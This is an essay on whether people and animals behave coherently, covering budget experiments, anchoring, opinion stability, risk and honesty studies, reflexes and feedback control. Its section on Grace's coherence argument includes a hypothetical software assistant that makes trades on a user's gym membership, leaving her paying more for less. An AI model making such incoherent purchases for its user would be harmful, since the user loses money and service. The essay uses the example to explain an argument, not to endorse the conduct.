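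The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a participant's contradictions. In an earlier laboratory version, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, although they faced 50 budgets and so had more chances to contradict themselves. Among the Dutch participants, older people scored 5.1 percentage points lower than younger ones, and people on low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than people on high incomes.

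Choi and colleagues also found that more consistent people were richer. Among 517 households, those where the person handling the money scored one standard deviation higher had about 18% more wealth, after allowing for income, education, age and family structure. Adding income from earlier years barely changed the result. This suggests that the index measures a trait that carries over to other decisions, but it doesn't show that inconsistency made anyone poorer. The estimate is also rough, and it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance when the economists measured wealth in euros instead of logarithms.

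Other experiments have found more contradictions. Andreoni and Miller report that in an experiment by Mattei with eight goods and twenty budgets, between 30% and 50% of participants violated GARP, though nearly all would have if they had chosen at random. Sippel also had students choose among eight goods. Harbaugh and colleagues report that 24 of the 42 students violated GARP, while Andreoni and Miller put the share at 95%. People seem to find it easier to be consistent when sharing money, or choosing between crisps and juice, than when choosing among eight goods.

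### Consistency without a purpose

Choi and colleagues seem too strict in holding that a person's choices cannot be purposeful if no utility function fits them. The café customer may have wanted plenty of coffee for a week of early starts and plenty of tea the week after, and had a good reason for each order.

A perfect score also doesn't show that someone had a purpose. A participant who put everything in the left-hand account, whatever the prices, would score 1, and 29 of the Dutch participants did something close to this. That is a strange choice when both accounts are equally likely to pay out, because it often means buying the more expensive one. To catch such cases, Choi and colleagues added a copy of each person's choices with the two accounts swapped, then recalculated the index. Someone who cares only about the money should be equally consistent in the combined set. The average score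 fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

Harbaugh and colleagues came across another way to get a perfect score. They first tried to use economics lecturers and graduate students as their standard of adult rationality. These participants knew the theory and feared embarrassment, so most chose all crisps or all juice on every page, knowing this would keep them consistent. They said afterwards that getting the snacks they liked had come second.

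### Prices from a social security number

The lecturers were consistent on purpose. Ariely and colleagues argued in 2003 that ordinary consumers may do something similar without noticing, by making up a value the first time someone asks and then keeping later answers in line with it. They called this coherent arbitrariness.

In one experiment, 55 business students looked at six products, including a cordless keyboard, a cordless trackball and two bottles of wine. For each product, the students wrote down whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. They knew they might really have to buy something at these prices. The fifth of the class with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard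 above the trackball, and the higher-rated wine above the other.

Each student's prices were orderly, so a revealed preference test would have found little wrong with them. The oddity appears only when one compares students with different numbers. Ariely and colleagues suggest that a person starts with a range of acceptable prices, perhaps $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine. If she agrees to $25, for whatever reason, she then has to value the better wine at more than $25, and her later answers stay consistent with her earlier ones. They point out that someone who remembered all her choices and wanted to be consistent would never break the axioms, even if her first choice had been arbitrary.

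The students may not have known what the products were worth and may have taken any number as a hint, so the next experiments used something people could try for themselves, an unpleasant high-pitched noise. Participants listened to it, said whether they would hear it again for a certain sum, and then named the least they would accept for noises of different lengths. In one version, 132 people were first asked about 10 cents, 50 cents or no sum. Those who started from 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who started from 10. All three groups asked for more money for longer noises, in much the same proportions, and the amounts they asked for had not moved closer together after nine rounds.

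The order of the questions also mattered. People asked for an average of $5.16 to hear a ten-minute noise when they priced it first, and $7.15 when they priced it last, after two shorter ones. They seem to have settled on a figure for whichever noise came first, then adjusted it up for longer noises and down for shorter ones.

At the end of one experiment, participants also ranked the noise among ten other nuisances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or running out of toothpaste at night. But their arbitrary starting number had no detectable effect on where they put it. So they may have had a fairly settled view of how bad the noise was, but not of how much money that was worth.

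Later researchers have disagreed about the size of the effect. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the experiment with common market goods and found very weak effects, according to an abstract that Collins quotes in *Replicating anchoring effects*. Another team repeated the noise experiment and worried that the original finding was a false positive. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, replied that the effect in the new data was smaller in cents but comparable in relative terms. It also concluded, from the spread of significance levels in the original studies, that selective reporting was unlikely to explain their results. One of the bloggers repeats the social security experiment with his students every year, and the blog lists this among the successful replications.

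The effect is probably real for things people have never had to price, like a minute of noise, and less dependable for things they often buy. If so, the high scores in the budget experiments are easier to trust for crisps and juice than for trade-offs the participants had never met, such as how much to give up so that a stranger gets one point.

### The money pump

The usual argument against being inconsistent is that it costs money. Suppose the driver has the circular preferences described earlier, for car over bicycle, bicycle over bus and bus over car, and has a bus ticket for tomorrow. A trader offers her a hired bicycle in exchange for the ticket and 10p, and she accepts. She then pays another 10p to swap the bicycle for a parking permit, and another 10p to swap the permit for a bus ticket. She now has the ticket she began with and 30p less, and the trader can start again. Economists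 call this a money pump, and Choi and colleagues cite it as a reason to treat consistency as a crucial test of good decisions.

In practice she can easily escape by stopping when she is offered the bus ticket again, and few people ever meet a trader with the knowledge and time to exploit their preferences. But to stop, she must refuse a swap that she regards as an improvement, so her circular preferences are a problem for her whether she trades or not.

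It is less obvious that her own preferences give her a reason to get rid of the circle. Suppose she values a taxi ride at exactly £5 in some comparisons and exactly £10 in others. She can then swap £10 for a taxi ride and the ride for £5, and regard both swaps as fair. We would say that she has lost £5. She could reply that she has exchanged equals for equals, and nothing in her valuations favours our description over hers. We can favour ours because hardly any person would give up preferring more money to less, other things being equal, in order to keep their other preferences. This might not be true of every creature.

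Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that an incoherent creature might have no reason, by its own standards, to become coherent, though she guesses that such creatures often want to. She argues more modestly that incoherence creates incentives for change. The creature may notice that it is wasting effort and revise its preferences, its makers, if it has any, may revise them, or it may lose out to more coherent rivals. She writes about advanced AI but means the argument to apply to anything with preferences.

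She is answering Rohin Shah, who relied on the point that one can invent a goal to fit any behaviour. For example, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home may just have wanted a few days there, so they haven't fallen for a money pump. A demand for coherence then seems unable to change what anyone does.

Grace replies that whether a creature is coherent depends on the preferences it really has, not on whether an observer can invent a suitable goal for it. She compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree on whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second is much more likely to drive off once the argument is over. In another example, a software assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts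 a $1 discount that limits her to evenings. She now pays $6 for less than she had at $5. The assistant may simply enjoy agreeing to things, but if it wants her to have both a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently each time, it has a reason to change.

She also expects such changes to leave a creature pursuing roughly what it pursued before, with less waste. If it has been treating a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on about twelve, and is much less likely to start caring about one exact sequence of trades. This is plausible, but she offers it only as a hypothesis.

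The reply to Shah works only if the creature has internal preferences separate from its behaviour. A realist about mental states can easily accept this. On a view like Dennett's, the two parked cars differ only in what their passengers would do next. Grace says that if a creature has nothing like preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways, the argument may not apply to it, although competition might still favour creatures that waste less.

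How strong is the pressure? Grace notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not been enough to make human beings coherent, and that hypocrisy may even pay in a social species. The budget experiments give a mixed picture:

- Children become more consistent between 7 and 11, but Harbaugh and colleagues found no significant further gain by 21.
- When they let participants revise their answers, seven-year-olds who changed more of them ended up with fewer violations than their first answers would have predicted. Older participants did not improve in this way.
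- If a lifetime of small losses taught people to be consistent, older adults should do best, and in the Dutch study they did worst. Ageing may also make the task harder, and that could hide any learning.
- The link between consistency and wealth fits the idea that consistent people gain an advantage, but it would also appear if some third ability helped with both.

So there may well be a pressure towards coherence, but it looks weak, at least in adults choosing between small sums.

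Even strong pressure of this kind would not correct preferences that are arbitrary but consistent. If a student offers $56 for a keyboard because of her social security number and keeps all her other prices in line with that, no trader can make money by leading her through a circle of trades. Ariely and colleagues tested whether a market would correct such preferences by having 53 students, in groups of six to eight, bid against one another for the chance to earn money by listening to the noise. Some groups had first considered a price of 10 cents and others a price of $1. Over nine rounds the bids within each group drew closer together, but the difference between the two sets of groups remained. The average payment for a noise was 8 cents in the groups that had considered 10 cents and 59 cents in those that had considered $1.

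## How steady beliefs, preferences and conduct are over time

The modern budget experiments each took place in one sitting, so they can't show whether people's preferences last. Other researchers have gone back to the same people later to measure their political opinions, appetite for risk and honesty again, and many of the early results make people look surprisingly unsteady.

### Political opinions

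Over four years in the late 1950s, interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times, about two years apart. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, reported that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. He estimated from votes in Congress that about 18 in 20 members would have taken the same side.

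Converse had evidence that the voters had not changed their minds. If people change their minds gradually, a recent answer should be a better guide to the next one than an old answer is. But people's first answers were as good a guide to their third answers as their second answers were. He concluded that on some questions the public consisted of two groups, one with opinions that never changed and one that answered at random.

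If everyone asked the typical question either had a fixed opinion or picked a side at random, we could work out the size of each group. Let s be the share with a fixed opinion. All of them would take the same side in two interviews, and so would half of the others, by chance. Since 13 in 20 people took the same side twice, s + (1 − s)/2 = 13/20, so s = 0.3. The other seven in ten would have had no opinion on a matter that politicians had fought over for years. Even among people who took the same side in three interviews in a row, more than a third would have done so by chance.

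The two-group model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, which was whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power. Converse had picked this question as his test because it was abstract and because little had happened in those years to change a real opinion about it. The model fitted the other questions less well, and he supposed that a small third group really had changed sides on them.

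People's opinions were also only weakly related to one another. Converse measured what he called constraint, or how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. On a scale where 0 means no association, the average for pairs of questions on domestic policy was 0.53 among candidates for Congress in 1958 but only 0.23 among the public. Even candidates' domestic and foreign opinions were more closely related, at 0.25, than the public's opinions within either field. Members of the public who wanted more government welfare services were, if anything, keener than others to cut taxes.

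Converse argued against the idea that ordinary people's opinions fit together in private ways that a national average hides. Someone with a private system of opinions should still give the same answers two years later, he reasoned, but the answers in his data changed too much.

He also doubted that logic held the candidates' opinions together. In his view a tiny number of people put together packages of opinions, and everyone else learns what belongs in a package, often without learning why. An outsider can't deduce which opinions a package contains. For example, the Shakers, a celibate religious sect, dressed plainly and kept out of politics, so visitors who knew the Amish expected them to distrust machines. But the Shakers prized labour-saving devices and built an early washing machine.

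A later test supports him on this point. Coppock and Green (2022) found that even elites lack constraint in a second sense, since changing one of their opinions does not change related ones. One of their experiments suggests that elites' opinions may still line up at any given moment partly because other people are more likely to criticize them for being inconsistent.

Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder argued in 2008 that Converse had mistaken poor measurement for a lack of opinions. Someone who generally wants the government to do less may give the opposite answer to a question about power stations because of its wording. When they averaged each person's answers to many questions on one broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy, the averages were much steadier than single answers. With enough questions, the averages were almost as steady as party loyalty,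 which Converse had found to be far steadier than opinions on policy.

Measurement error would also explain why people's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. If everyone has a fixed opinion but misreports it a little each time, and the errors are unrelated, an answer from four years ago predicts the current one as well as an answer from two years ago does. So we can't tell from this pattern alone whether people had no opinion or the questions measured their opinions badly.

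Bad questions probably aren't the whole explanation. Converse found that people who had raised a particular controversy unprompted in their interviews gave much steadier answers on it, so the questions seem to have worked well enough for people who cared. I think many people have a lasting general outlook but no opinion on many specific issues.

 The driver may think for decades that taxes are too high and never form a view on who should own the power stations.

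People can manage without a settled opinion on a survey question if nothing they do depends on it. Converse suspected that the ordinary citizen had never thought about one such question before and never would again except in an interview. His results are therefore a poor guide to the beliefs people act on every day. If a driver's belief that a bridge is shut came and went at random, for instance, she would keep ending up at the barrier.

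### Appetite for risk

Economic theory often treats preferences, including willingness to take risks, as fixed. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, tested this with data on 579,114 people from 33 long-running surveys. They sorted 358 measures of risk preference into three kinds.

| Kind of measure | Example | Reliability | Average correlation with others of its kind |
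|---|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness | Whether one generally likes to take risks | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported conduct | Number of alcoholic drinks in the past week | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Laboratory task | Choosing between lotteries | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Reliability here is the share of the differences between people that is not random error, so it is roughly the correlation expected if people were asked again before anything had changed. The correlations fell over longer gaps, more so for the two kinds of self-report than for laboratory tasks. Stated willingness was steadiest in middle age. On average, the self-reports were somewhat less steady than measures of the main personality traits. These correlations show only whether people keep their places relative to one another, so they would not fall if everyone grew more cautious by the same amount.

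Laboratory tasks gave far less stable results over time than self-reports, even though a task usually involves several choices and a self-report is usually a single question. One possible explanation is that people approach a task differently on different days but stick to one approach within a session. The people in the Dutch budget experiment, for example, might have chosen just as consistently a month later, but with a different attitude to risk. Bagaïni and colleagues mention other possibilities. The tasks may partly measure skill with numbers, they may need many more choices than they usually include, and their tight structure may hide differences between people. The figure of 0.25 could therefore be due as much to the tasks as to any change in what people want.

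The three kinds of measure barely correlated with one another either, averaging about 0.1 or less. Random error can't explain correlations this low, because two measures with reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.60 should correlate at about √(0.61 × 0.60), or 0.6, if they capture the same trait. So people who say they like taking risks are, on average, only slightly more likely to report risky conduct. They need not be inconsistent, since someone can love climbing cliffs, hate losing money and not own a car. But a single general appetite for risk is unlikely to explain all these choices.

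Preferences can also change from day to day for traceable reasons. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) reports daily measurements of 2,266 people during the pandemic. Their risk aversion and patience shifted with the daily change in national COVID-19 hospital admissions. A researcher who compared only two of those days might have attributed the shifts to error. Whether the shifts count as incoherence depends on the reason for them. Someone who expects to lose her job has good reason to treat a gamble differently, but someone who is merely rattled by the news may not.

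### Tests of honesty

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when they seemed unlikely to get caught. The correlation between a child's honesty in any two situations was only about 0.2. If half the children cheat in each situation, a correlation of 0.2 means that 60% of those who are honest in the first are also honest in the second, compared with 40% of those who cheat in the first.

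The psychologist Walter Mischel argued in 1968 that correlations this low were typical, and that his colleagues had put too much faith in broad traits such as honesty. Philosophers began paying significantly more attention to the evidence on character around the turn of the century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016). Some, including Gilbert Harman, argued that belief in moral character is unsupported and dangerous.

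In 1979, Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel that psychologists had been looking at single acts, which is like judging a pupil's French by one question. When Epstein averaged people's behaviour over many days, the average from one set of days predicted the average from another much better than behaviour on one day predicted behaviour on the next.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the improvement. If behaviour on single occasions correlates at r, averages over k occasions correlate at

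kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.2 and k = 20, this is 4/4.8, or 0.83. Averages of five occasions would correlate at 0.56, and averages of ten at 0.71.

Suppose that a child's honesty depends partly on a lasting tendency and partly on the occasion, such as how hard the test is. If the correlation between any two occasions is 0.2, the tendency accounts for 0.2 of the variation between children and the occasion for the other 0.8. Averaging over 20 occasions leaves the tendency's 0.2 unchanged but cuts the occasion's 0.8 to a twentieth, 0.04, because a hard test one day offsets an easy one on another. The tendency then accounts for 0.2/0.24, or 0.83, of the variation in the averages.

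The calculation assumes that the peculiarities of one occasion are unrelated to those of the next. If the same friend sits next to the child and passes him the answers every time, the friend's influence won't average out and will look like part of the child's character.

Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley (1983), in *Behavioral development and construct validity*, extended Epstein's argument to a dozen areas of research, from the link between personality and behaviour to emotionality in animals. They argued that researchers had often assumed variables were unrelated because their studies averaged too few observations.

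This is a good answer to anyone who says that traits don't exist, but it is much less help in predicting a particular act. A child's average over 20 tests correlates only about 0.41 with the result of the twenty-first, and no number of earlier tests could raise that correlation above √0.2, or about 0.45. Mischel and Epstein could both have been right about the same children. The high correlation is relevant when a teacher wants to predict which pupils will have cheated most by the summer, and the low one when she wants to predict whether a pupil will cheat this afternoon.

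A high correlation between averages also doesn't show that every child has a tendency of his own. If half the children are honest 72% of the time and the other half 28% of the time, their behaviour on any two occasions correlates at 0.2. The correlation is the same if one child in ten is always honest, one in ten always cheats, and the other eight each have a 50% chance of being honest on each occasion. In both cases, averages over 20 occasions correlate at 0.83. The same problem affects the reply to Converse, because averages over many questions would look steady even if a minority leaned firmly left or right on everything and the rest had no opinions. Telling these two cases apart requires looking separately at the people who follow politics least.

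### Patterns across situations

Averaging can also hide consistent differences between people. Imagine two boys who each get into six fights over a summer. Ben fights only when other children tease him, and Sam only when an adult has told him off. Their averages are identical, yet anyone who knew them well could say which was likely to fight on a given afternoon.

Mischel and Yuichi Shoda looked for patterns like this among children at a summer camp. Observers recorded how each child behaved in recurring situations, such as teasing by another child or a warning from an adult. The researchers compared the child's behaviour in each situation with what was usual for that situation. A child who was unusually aggressive after warnings but not after teasing in one half of the observations tended to show the same pattern in the other half. So some of the variation in a person's behaviour that lowers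 correlations between situations is itself stable over time.

Sam's tendency to hit someone when an adult tells him off could fit either picture of behaviour. It may be a simple response to a trigger. Or Sam may want above all not to look weak in front of adults, a single goal that would explain both his fights and his good temper with other children. People with steady goals should behave differently in different circumstances, as a driver does when she brakes for a queue and speeds up on an open road. Seeing what Sam does in an unfamiliar situation, or once fighting no longer impresses anyone, would help show which explanation is right.

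### From attitudes to behaviour

Even a steady attitude explains little if people don't act on it. The correlations between stated willingness to take risks and actual risk-taking are only 0.1, though Bagaïni and colleagues note that they may partly reflect the gap between intention and behaviour. *Do risk, time and social preferences predict sustainable behavior* (2026), a meta-analysis, also found only a modest link between environmental behaviour and preferences measured in experiments. Concern for other people did predict greener behaviour, and predicted it better when the experimenters described the choices in terms of their real-world effects or worked outside the laboratory.

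An attitude may therefore predict behaviour better when the measure of it resembles the behaviour. Similarly, Bagaïni and colleagues found that two measures of risk preference agreed more when they concerned the same part of life, such as health or gambling. This mattered more than whether the measures were of the same type, such as self-reports of conduct. More considerations compete with a general attitude than with a specific one. Someone can care about the climate and still drive to work because the bus takes an hour and a half.

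Converse also discussed surveys in which most Americans supported familiar principles of freedom and tolerance, but much of this support disappeared when the questions turned to specific cases. He thought people sincerely held both opinions and had not noticed that the specific case fell under the principle.

Researchers may also have measured the wrong preferences. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, gave 658 adolescents choices for real rewards and measured two traits that simpler experiments leave out, prudence and temperance. Roughly, prudent people would rather face an unavoidable gamble when they are well off than when they are badly off, and temperate people would rather not face two gambles at once. Both traits were strongly related to the adolescents' health, addictive and financial behaviour. Schneider and Sutter warn that ignoring these traits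 can mislead researchers about how risk preferences relate to behaviour outside the laboratory.

A single act is also a poor test of an attitude, because whether the driver gives £5 to a flood appeal on Tuesday depends on whether she has any cash on her. Rushton and colleagues therefore include the link between attitudes and behaviour among their dozen areas. But averaging doesn't always strengthen a weak correlation. Many of the questions about risky conduct already covered a week or a month, and the answers still correlated only weakly with people's stated willingness to take risks.

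### What a steady average leaves open

Epstein's argument makes it hard to maintain that people's conduct depends only on the situation they are in, but it doesn't show that lasting goals keep conduct steady. In the risk data, the steadiest conduct was smoking, with a reliability of 0.91, and few smokers weigh the pros and cons of each cigarette. Bagaïni and colleagues point out that such measures capture addiction and opportunity as well as willingness to take risks.

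Someone who keeps the same job, kitchen and route to work meets much the same triggers every day. Her habits would keep her average behaviour steady even if she had no lasting goals, and observing her for longer would not show whether she had any, because her surroundings would still be the same. If she has moved money into savings every payday for five years, that doesn't show whether she has wanted a house the whole time. It would be better evidence if she kept saving after changing jobs, banks and paydays.

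A correlation between different situations can be better evidence of coherent behaviour than a higher correlation between repetitions of the same situation. The correlation of 0.2 that Hartshorne and May found is low, but a habit tied to one classroom could not have produced it. The children must have carried something from one situation to another, though it may have been only a fear of getting caught.

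## What reflexes and feedback loops can do without a purpose

A reflex is the simplest mechanism that could keep behaviour orderly without a goal. When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, the tap stretches the muscle at the front of the thigh. Sensors in the muscle send a signal along a nerve to the spinal cord, where it passes to nerve cells that lead back to the same muscle. The muscle contracts and the leg kicks. This path, called a reflex arc, doesn't pass through the brain, so the kick comes almost at once, whether or not it is useful to the patient.

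### Dewey's circuit

In the 1890s many psychologists hoped to explain behaviour in general this way. James Mark Baldwin divided the reaction to a sudden loud noise into three steps: a person hears the noise, it draws her attention, and she runs away.

The American philosopher John Dewey, in *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), objected that this leaves out what she was doing beforehand. The same noise is a different experience for someone reading a book and someone keeping watch alone on a dark night. Hearing is also partly an action, since she turns her head and tenses her ear muscles. The noise still matters once she starts to run, because she is running to get away from it, and her sense of where it came from keeps her going and steers her.

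Dewey's main example was a child who sees a candle, reaches for it, gets burned and pulls back. On the usual account, the light is a stimulus that makes her reach, and the burn is a second stimulus that makes her pull back. Dewey replied that the sequence begins with looking, which already involves moving the eyes and head. The child keeps looking throughout the reach, and her arm goes off course if her eyes wander. The burn then changes how the candle looks to her the next time, when she sees it as a light that hurts to touch. Dewey concluded that stimulus and response are phases of one coordinated act and form a circuit rather than an arc. The same event can be a response to what came before and a stimulus to what comes next.

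Dewey offered no measurements, but cognitive scientists still often use his paper, as Dong and Chen (2022) note in *Deweyan Reflex Arc*. Outside the doctor's office, even the knee jerk, where his argument looks weakest, is part of a circuit. When a standing person's knee starts to give way, the thigh muscle stretches and the reflex contracts it, which straightens the leg and removes the stretch. The circuit looks like an arc when a doctor's hammer stretches the muscle, because the stretch then has a cause unrelated to standing.

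A circuit need not have a purpose, though. Dewey observed that in a settled instinct, such as a hen sitting on eggs, each act leads to the next as if the whole sequence were arranged to serve a purpose. He left open whether the purpose was real, and said the same description would fit a harvesting machine.

### The goose and the wasp

Some animals perform sequences of movements that run to the end once begun. If an egg rolls out of a greylag goose's nest, she stretches her neck, puts her bill over the far side of the egg and draws it back towards her. In the 1930s Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen took the egg away after a goose had started, and she finished the movement without it. Ethologists, who study how animals behave in natural conditions, call such a sequence a fixed action pattern.

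Only part of the goose's behaviour is fixed. While she pulls, she normally moves her bill from side to side to stop the egg from rolling away, and these movements stopped when the egg was gone. The balancing therefore depends on the egg from moment to moment, but the pull, once started, does not. Eggs seldom vanish halfway back to the nest, so finishing the pull without one probably does geese very little harm.

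Philosophers have written more about a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. She paralyses a cricket to feed her young, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside, then comes out and pulls it in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again. In the popular version of the story, she repeats this for as long as the experimenter keeps moving the cricket, and once did it forty times. Daniel Dennett used the story for thirty years. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks thoughtful but is mechanical, and Dennett asked whether people might be sphexish too, only less obviously.

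*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre did get forty repeats from one wasp, and every other wasp he tried in her colony was just as persistent. But in another colony of the same species, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. The engineer Dean Wooldridge, whose 1963 book brought the story to cognitive scientists, mentioned none of this. His likely source described, later in the same paragraph, an American wasp that had stopped repeating the routine.

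Later observers got mixed results too:

- George and Elizabeth Peckham tested that American wasp on three days around 1900. She dropped the extra visit after about four repeats on two of the days and after seven on the other.
- In 1941 Baerends reported that a related species repeated the visit up to twenty times before breaking off. Teschner confirmed this in 1959, but found that another species did so no more than three or four times.
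- In 1985 Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey to fifteen different places. Twelve went back inside all fifteen times, ten pulled the prey in from one of the new places, five gave up looking for it, and four didn't finish for other reasons. When she finally left the prey where the wasp had put it, the wasp always took it in.

The visit may also be more useful than it looks. Some wasps go inside to turn round, so they can come out head first and seize the prey. Brockmann thought putting the prey back in position each time stops it from jamming in the tunnel.

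Escaping from the loop is not good evidence of a purpose by itself, because repeated triggering can weaken a response. In a more impressive case, Teschner saw a wasp carry a caterpillar up to her burrow on a steep sandy bank six times and lose it each time as she turned round. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle instead of the front and braked it with her legs while she turned. This was only one wasp, but she found a new means to the same end. Baerends showed that his wasps looked after several nests at once, inspected each, and brought more or fewer caterpillars depending on what they had found, sometimes a day later. An insect that is rigid about one step can therefore still adjust the task as a whole in response to results.

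Keijzer suggests that the story survived partly because it suited both sides. Those who thought minds were special could use it to deny that insects have them, and those who thought minds were machines could use it to show how easily a machine can pass for a mind.

### Defining purpose by feedback

The goose's balancing movements depend on the egg's position, which in turn depends on the movements. Engineers call this a feedback loop. Negative feedback shrinks a departure from some state, and positive feedback enlarges it.

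In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a final state, and "teleological" if the remaining distance from that state controls it. A clock's behaviour isn't purposeful in this sense, even though the clock serves its owner's purpose, because its hands aren't heading for any final position. The behaviour of a torpedo that homes in on a ship is both purposeful and teleological. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the idea grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

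This removed an old objection to talk of purposes, that a future event would have to cause a present one. The torpedo turns because of how far off course it is now. The definition also fits ordinary action, in that someone who decides to drink from a glass of water chooses the result and not the muscle movements, which vary with the position of the glass.

Fast movements are harder to classify. A snake strikes at a frog too quickly for signals from its eyes to correct the strike midway. Rosenblueth and colleagues counted this as purposeful behaviour without feedback, but also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback. The two claims are compatible only if the snake seeing the frog before it strikes counts as feedback.

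They also spoke of signals coming from the goal, but some goals can't send any. A driver may spend ten minutes searching her flat for car keys that she dropped in the street. Her search has a purpose, but she gets no signal from the keys to show how far away they are.

### Powers's test

The control engineer William Powers avoided this problem by placing the goal inside the creature. In *A brief introduction to Perceptual Control Theory*, he describes a driver keeping to her lane in a gusty crosswind. She can see where the car is, but nothing on the road marks where it ought to be, so she must carry a standard for how the road should look through the windscreen. She compares the view with this standard, which Powers calls a reference signal, and steers to reduce the difference. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), he says that another name for a natural reference signal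 is "purpose". The woman hunting for her keys also has a reference signal, since she can compare what she sees with what she is looking for even if the keys are not there.

An observer can't see a reference signal, but can look for its effects. On Powers's definition, a creature controls a quantity if it acts to cancel most of the effect of anything that disturbs that quantity. *The Nature of Robots* (Powers, 1979) turns this definition into a test. The observer disturbs a quantity and compares the effect with what it would be if nothing resisted. If the effect is much smaller than that, the observer looks for whatever is opposing the disturbance and for the sense that guides it, then blocks that sense. If the resistance stops, the creature was controlling the quantity.

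Suppose that a gust from the left would push the car 93 cm to the right over a few seconds if nobody steered. Let d be this push, s the shift that steering produces, and p the car's final distance from the driver's preferred position, counting distances to the right as positive. Then

p = d + s.

If she steers against any error with strength G, then s = −Gp, which gives

p = d/(1 + G).

Powers found that G was typically at least 30 when practised people used a stick to hold a marker still on a screen. If the driver's G is 30, the car ends up 93/(1 + 30) = 3 cm off, and her steering cancels the other 90 cm.

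The tester would now try weaker and stronger gusts, some from the right, and find that steering cancelled about 97% of each. The driver is using her eyes to guide the steering that opposes the gusts, so the last step is to cover the windscreen, preferably in a simulator. If the simulated car then drifts the full 93 cm, its position in the lane passes the test. The angle of the steering wheel fails because it changes with every gust. The car's compass heading might seem to pass on a straight road, but the driver lets it change at the first bend. So the test may require several kinds of disturbance to separate what she is controlling from things that merely change with it.

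The calculation ignores delay, which can make corrections overshoot. If the driver noticed the error of 93 cm and made the whole correction in one step, she would steer the car 30 × 93 cm, or almost 28 metres, to the left, and her next correction would be worse. Powers showed that a loop working in steps can still settle if each step makes only a small fraction of the calculated correction. With G = 30, the best fraction is 1/31. With any fraction above 2/31, the car swings further out each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues pointed to a similar failure in people with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth.

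Control can also look like a response to a stimulus. In the experiment that Powers described in 1979, three markers drifted across a screen, each pushed by its own invisible disturbance. The participant chose one marker and held it still with a handle. The handle's position correlated with that marker's disturbance at about 0.995 in magnitude, but with the marker's position at only about 0.1, even though the participant could see the marker and not the disturbance. Someone who looked only at the correlations would conclude that people respond to the disturbance and ignore the marker. Similarly, the movements of a car's steering wheel track the wind, even though a driver in a closed car cannot feel it.

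Powers thought this proved that the life sciences had been using the wrong model, but that is a broad conclusion to draw from one kind of task. The result does show that a strong correlation between an outside event and a movement can be misleading when the movement affects what the creature senses. This is less of a problem for a snake's strike, which is over before any feedback arrives.

Real steering may not be a smooth loop either. The Association for Psychological Science's *Unraveling Mysteries of Safe Steering with Behavioral Science* reports Benderius and Markkula's finding that drivers seem to correct their course in ready-made bursts. These resemble the movements people make when reaching for something, which are faster over longer distances but take the same time. A driver who steers in bursts would still pass Powers's test as long as the bursts cancelled the wind, so the test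 shows what she is keeping steady but not how she does it.

The test also doesn't show that she wants it. The Psychologist, a magazine, gives the example of a sugary meal, which disturbs a person's blood glucose and sets off changes that bring it back down. Blood glucose would pass the test even in people who have never heard of blood glucose. The body regulates it whatever they believe or want, so this is control without purposeful action as defined here.

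### How selection makes reflexes agree

A creature's many reflexes and feedback loops must not undo one another, and much of the coordination this requires is wired in. In the knee jerk, the signal that makes the muscle at the front of the thigh contract also relaxes the muscle at the back, which would otherwise resist the kick. When someone treads on a drawing pin, one reflex lifts that foot while another stiffens the opposite leg to take the weight.

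An informal blog post, *Agency and Coherence*, explains how coherent behaviour could arise without planning. Its example is a population of creatures that copy themselves and have random reflexes, each of which turns one situation into another. Some creatures go round in circles, turning A into B, B into C and C back into A. Others reach a useful situation by a wasteful route. A few never double back, and if the situation they reach helps them to reproduce, their kind will spread.

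A small lake animal might swim down when the light is too bright and up when the water is too cold. In one variety, light drives the animal down from anywhere above 8 metres and cold drives it up from anywhere below 5 metres. Between those depths both reflexes fire at once, and it uses up energy going nowhere. In a second variety, light acts only above 5 metres and cold only below 8, so the animal can rest in between. If the wasted energy reduces the first variety's offspring by 2% in each generation, and the two begin in equal numbers, then after 100 generations there are 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13, of the first for every one of the second. After 200 generations the first variety makes up less than 2% of the population. Almost all the animals then behave coherently, although nothing inside them compares one reflex with the other.

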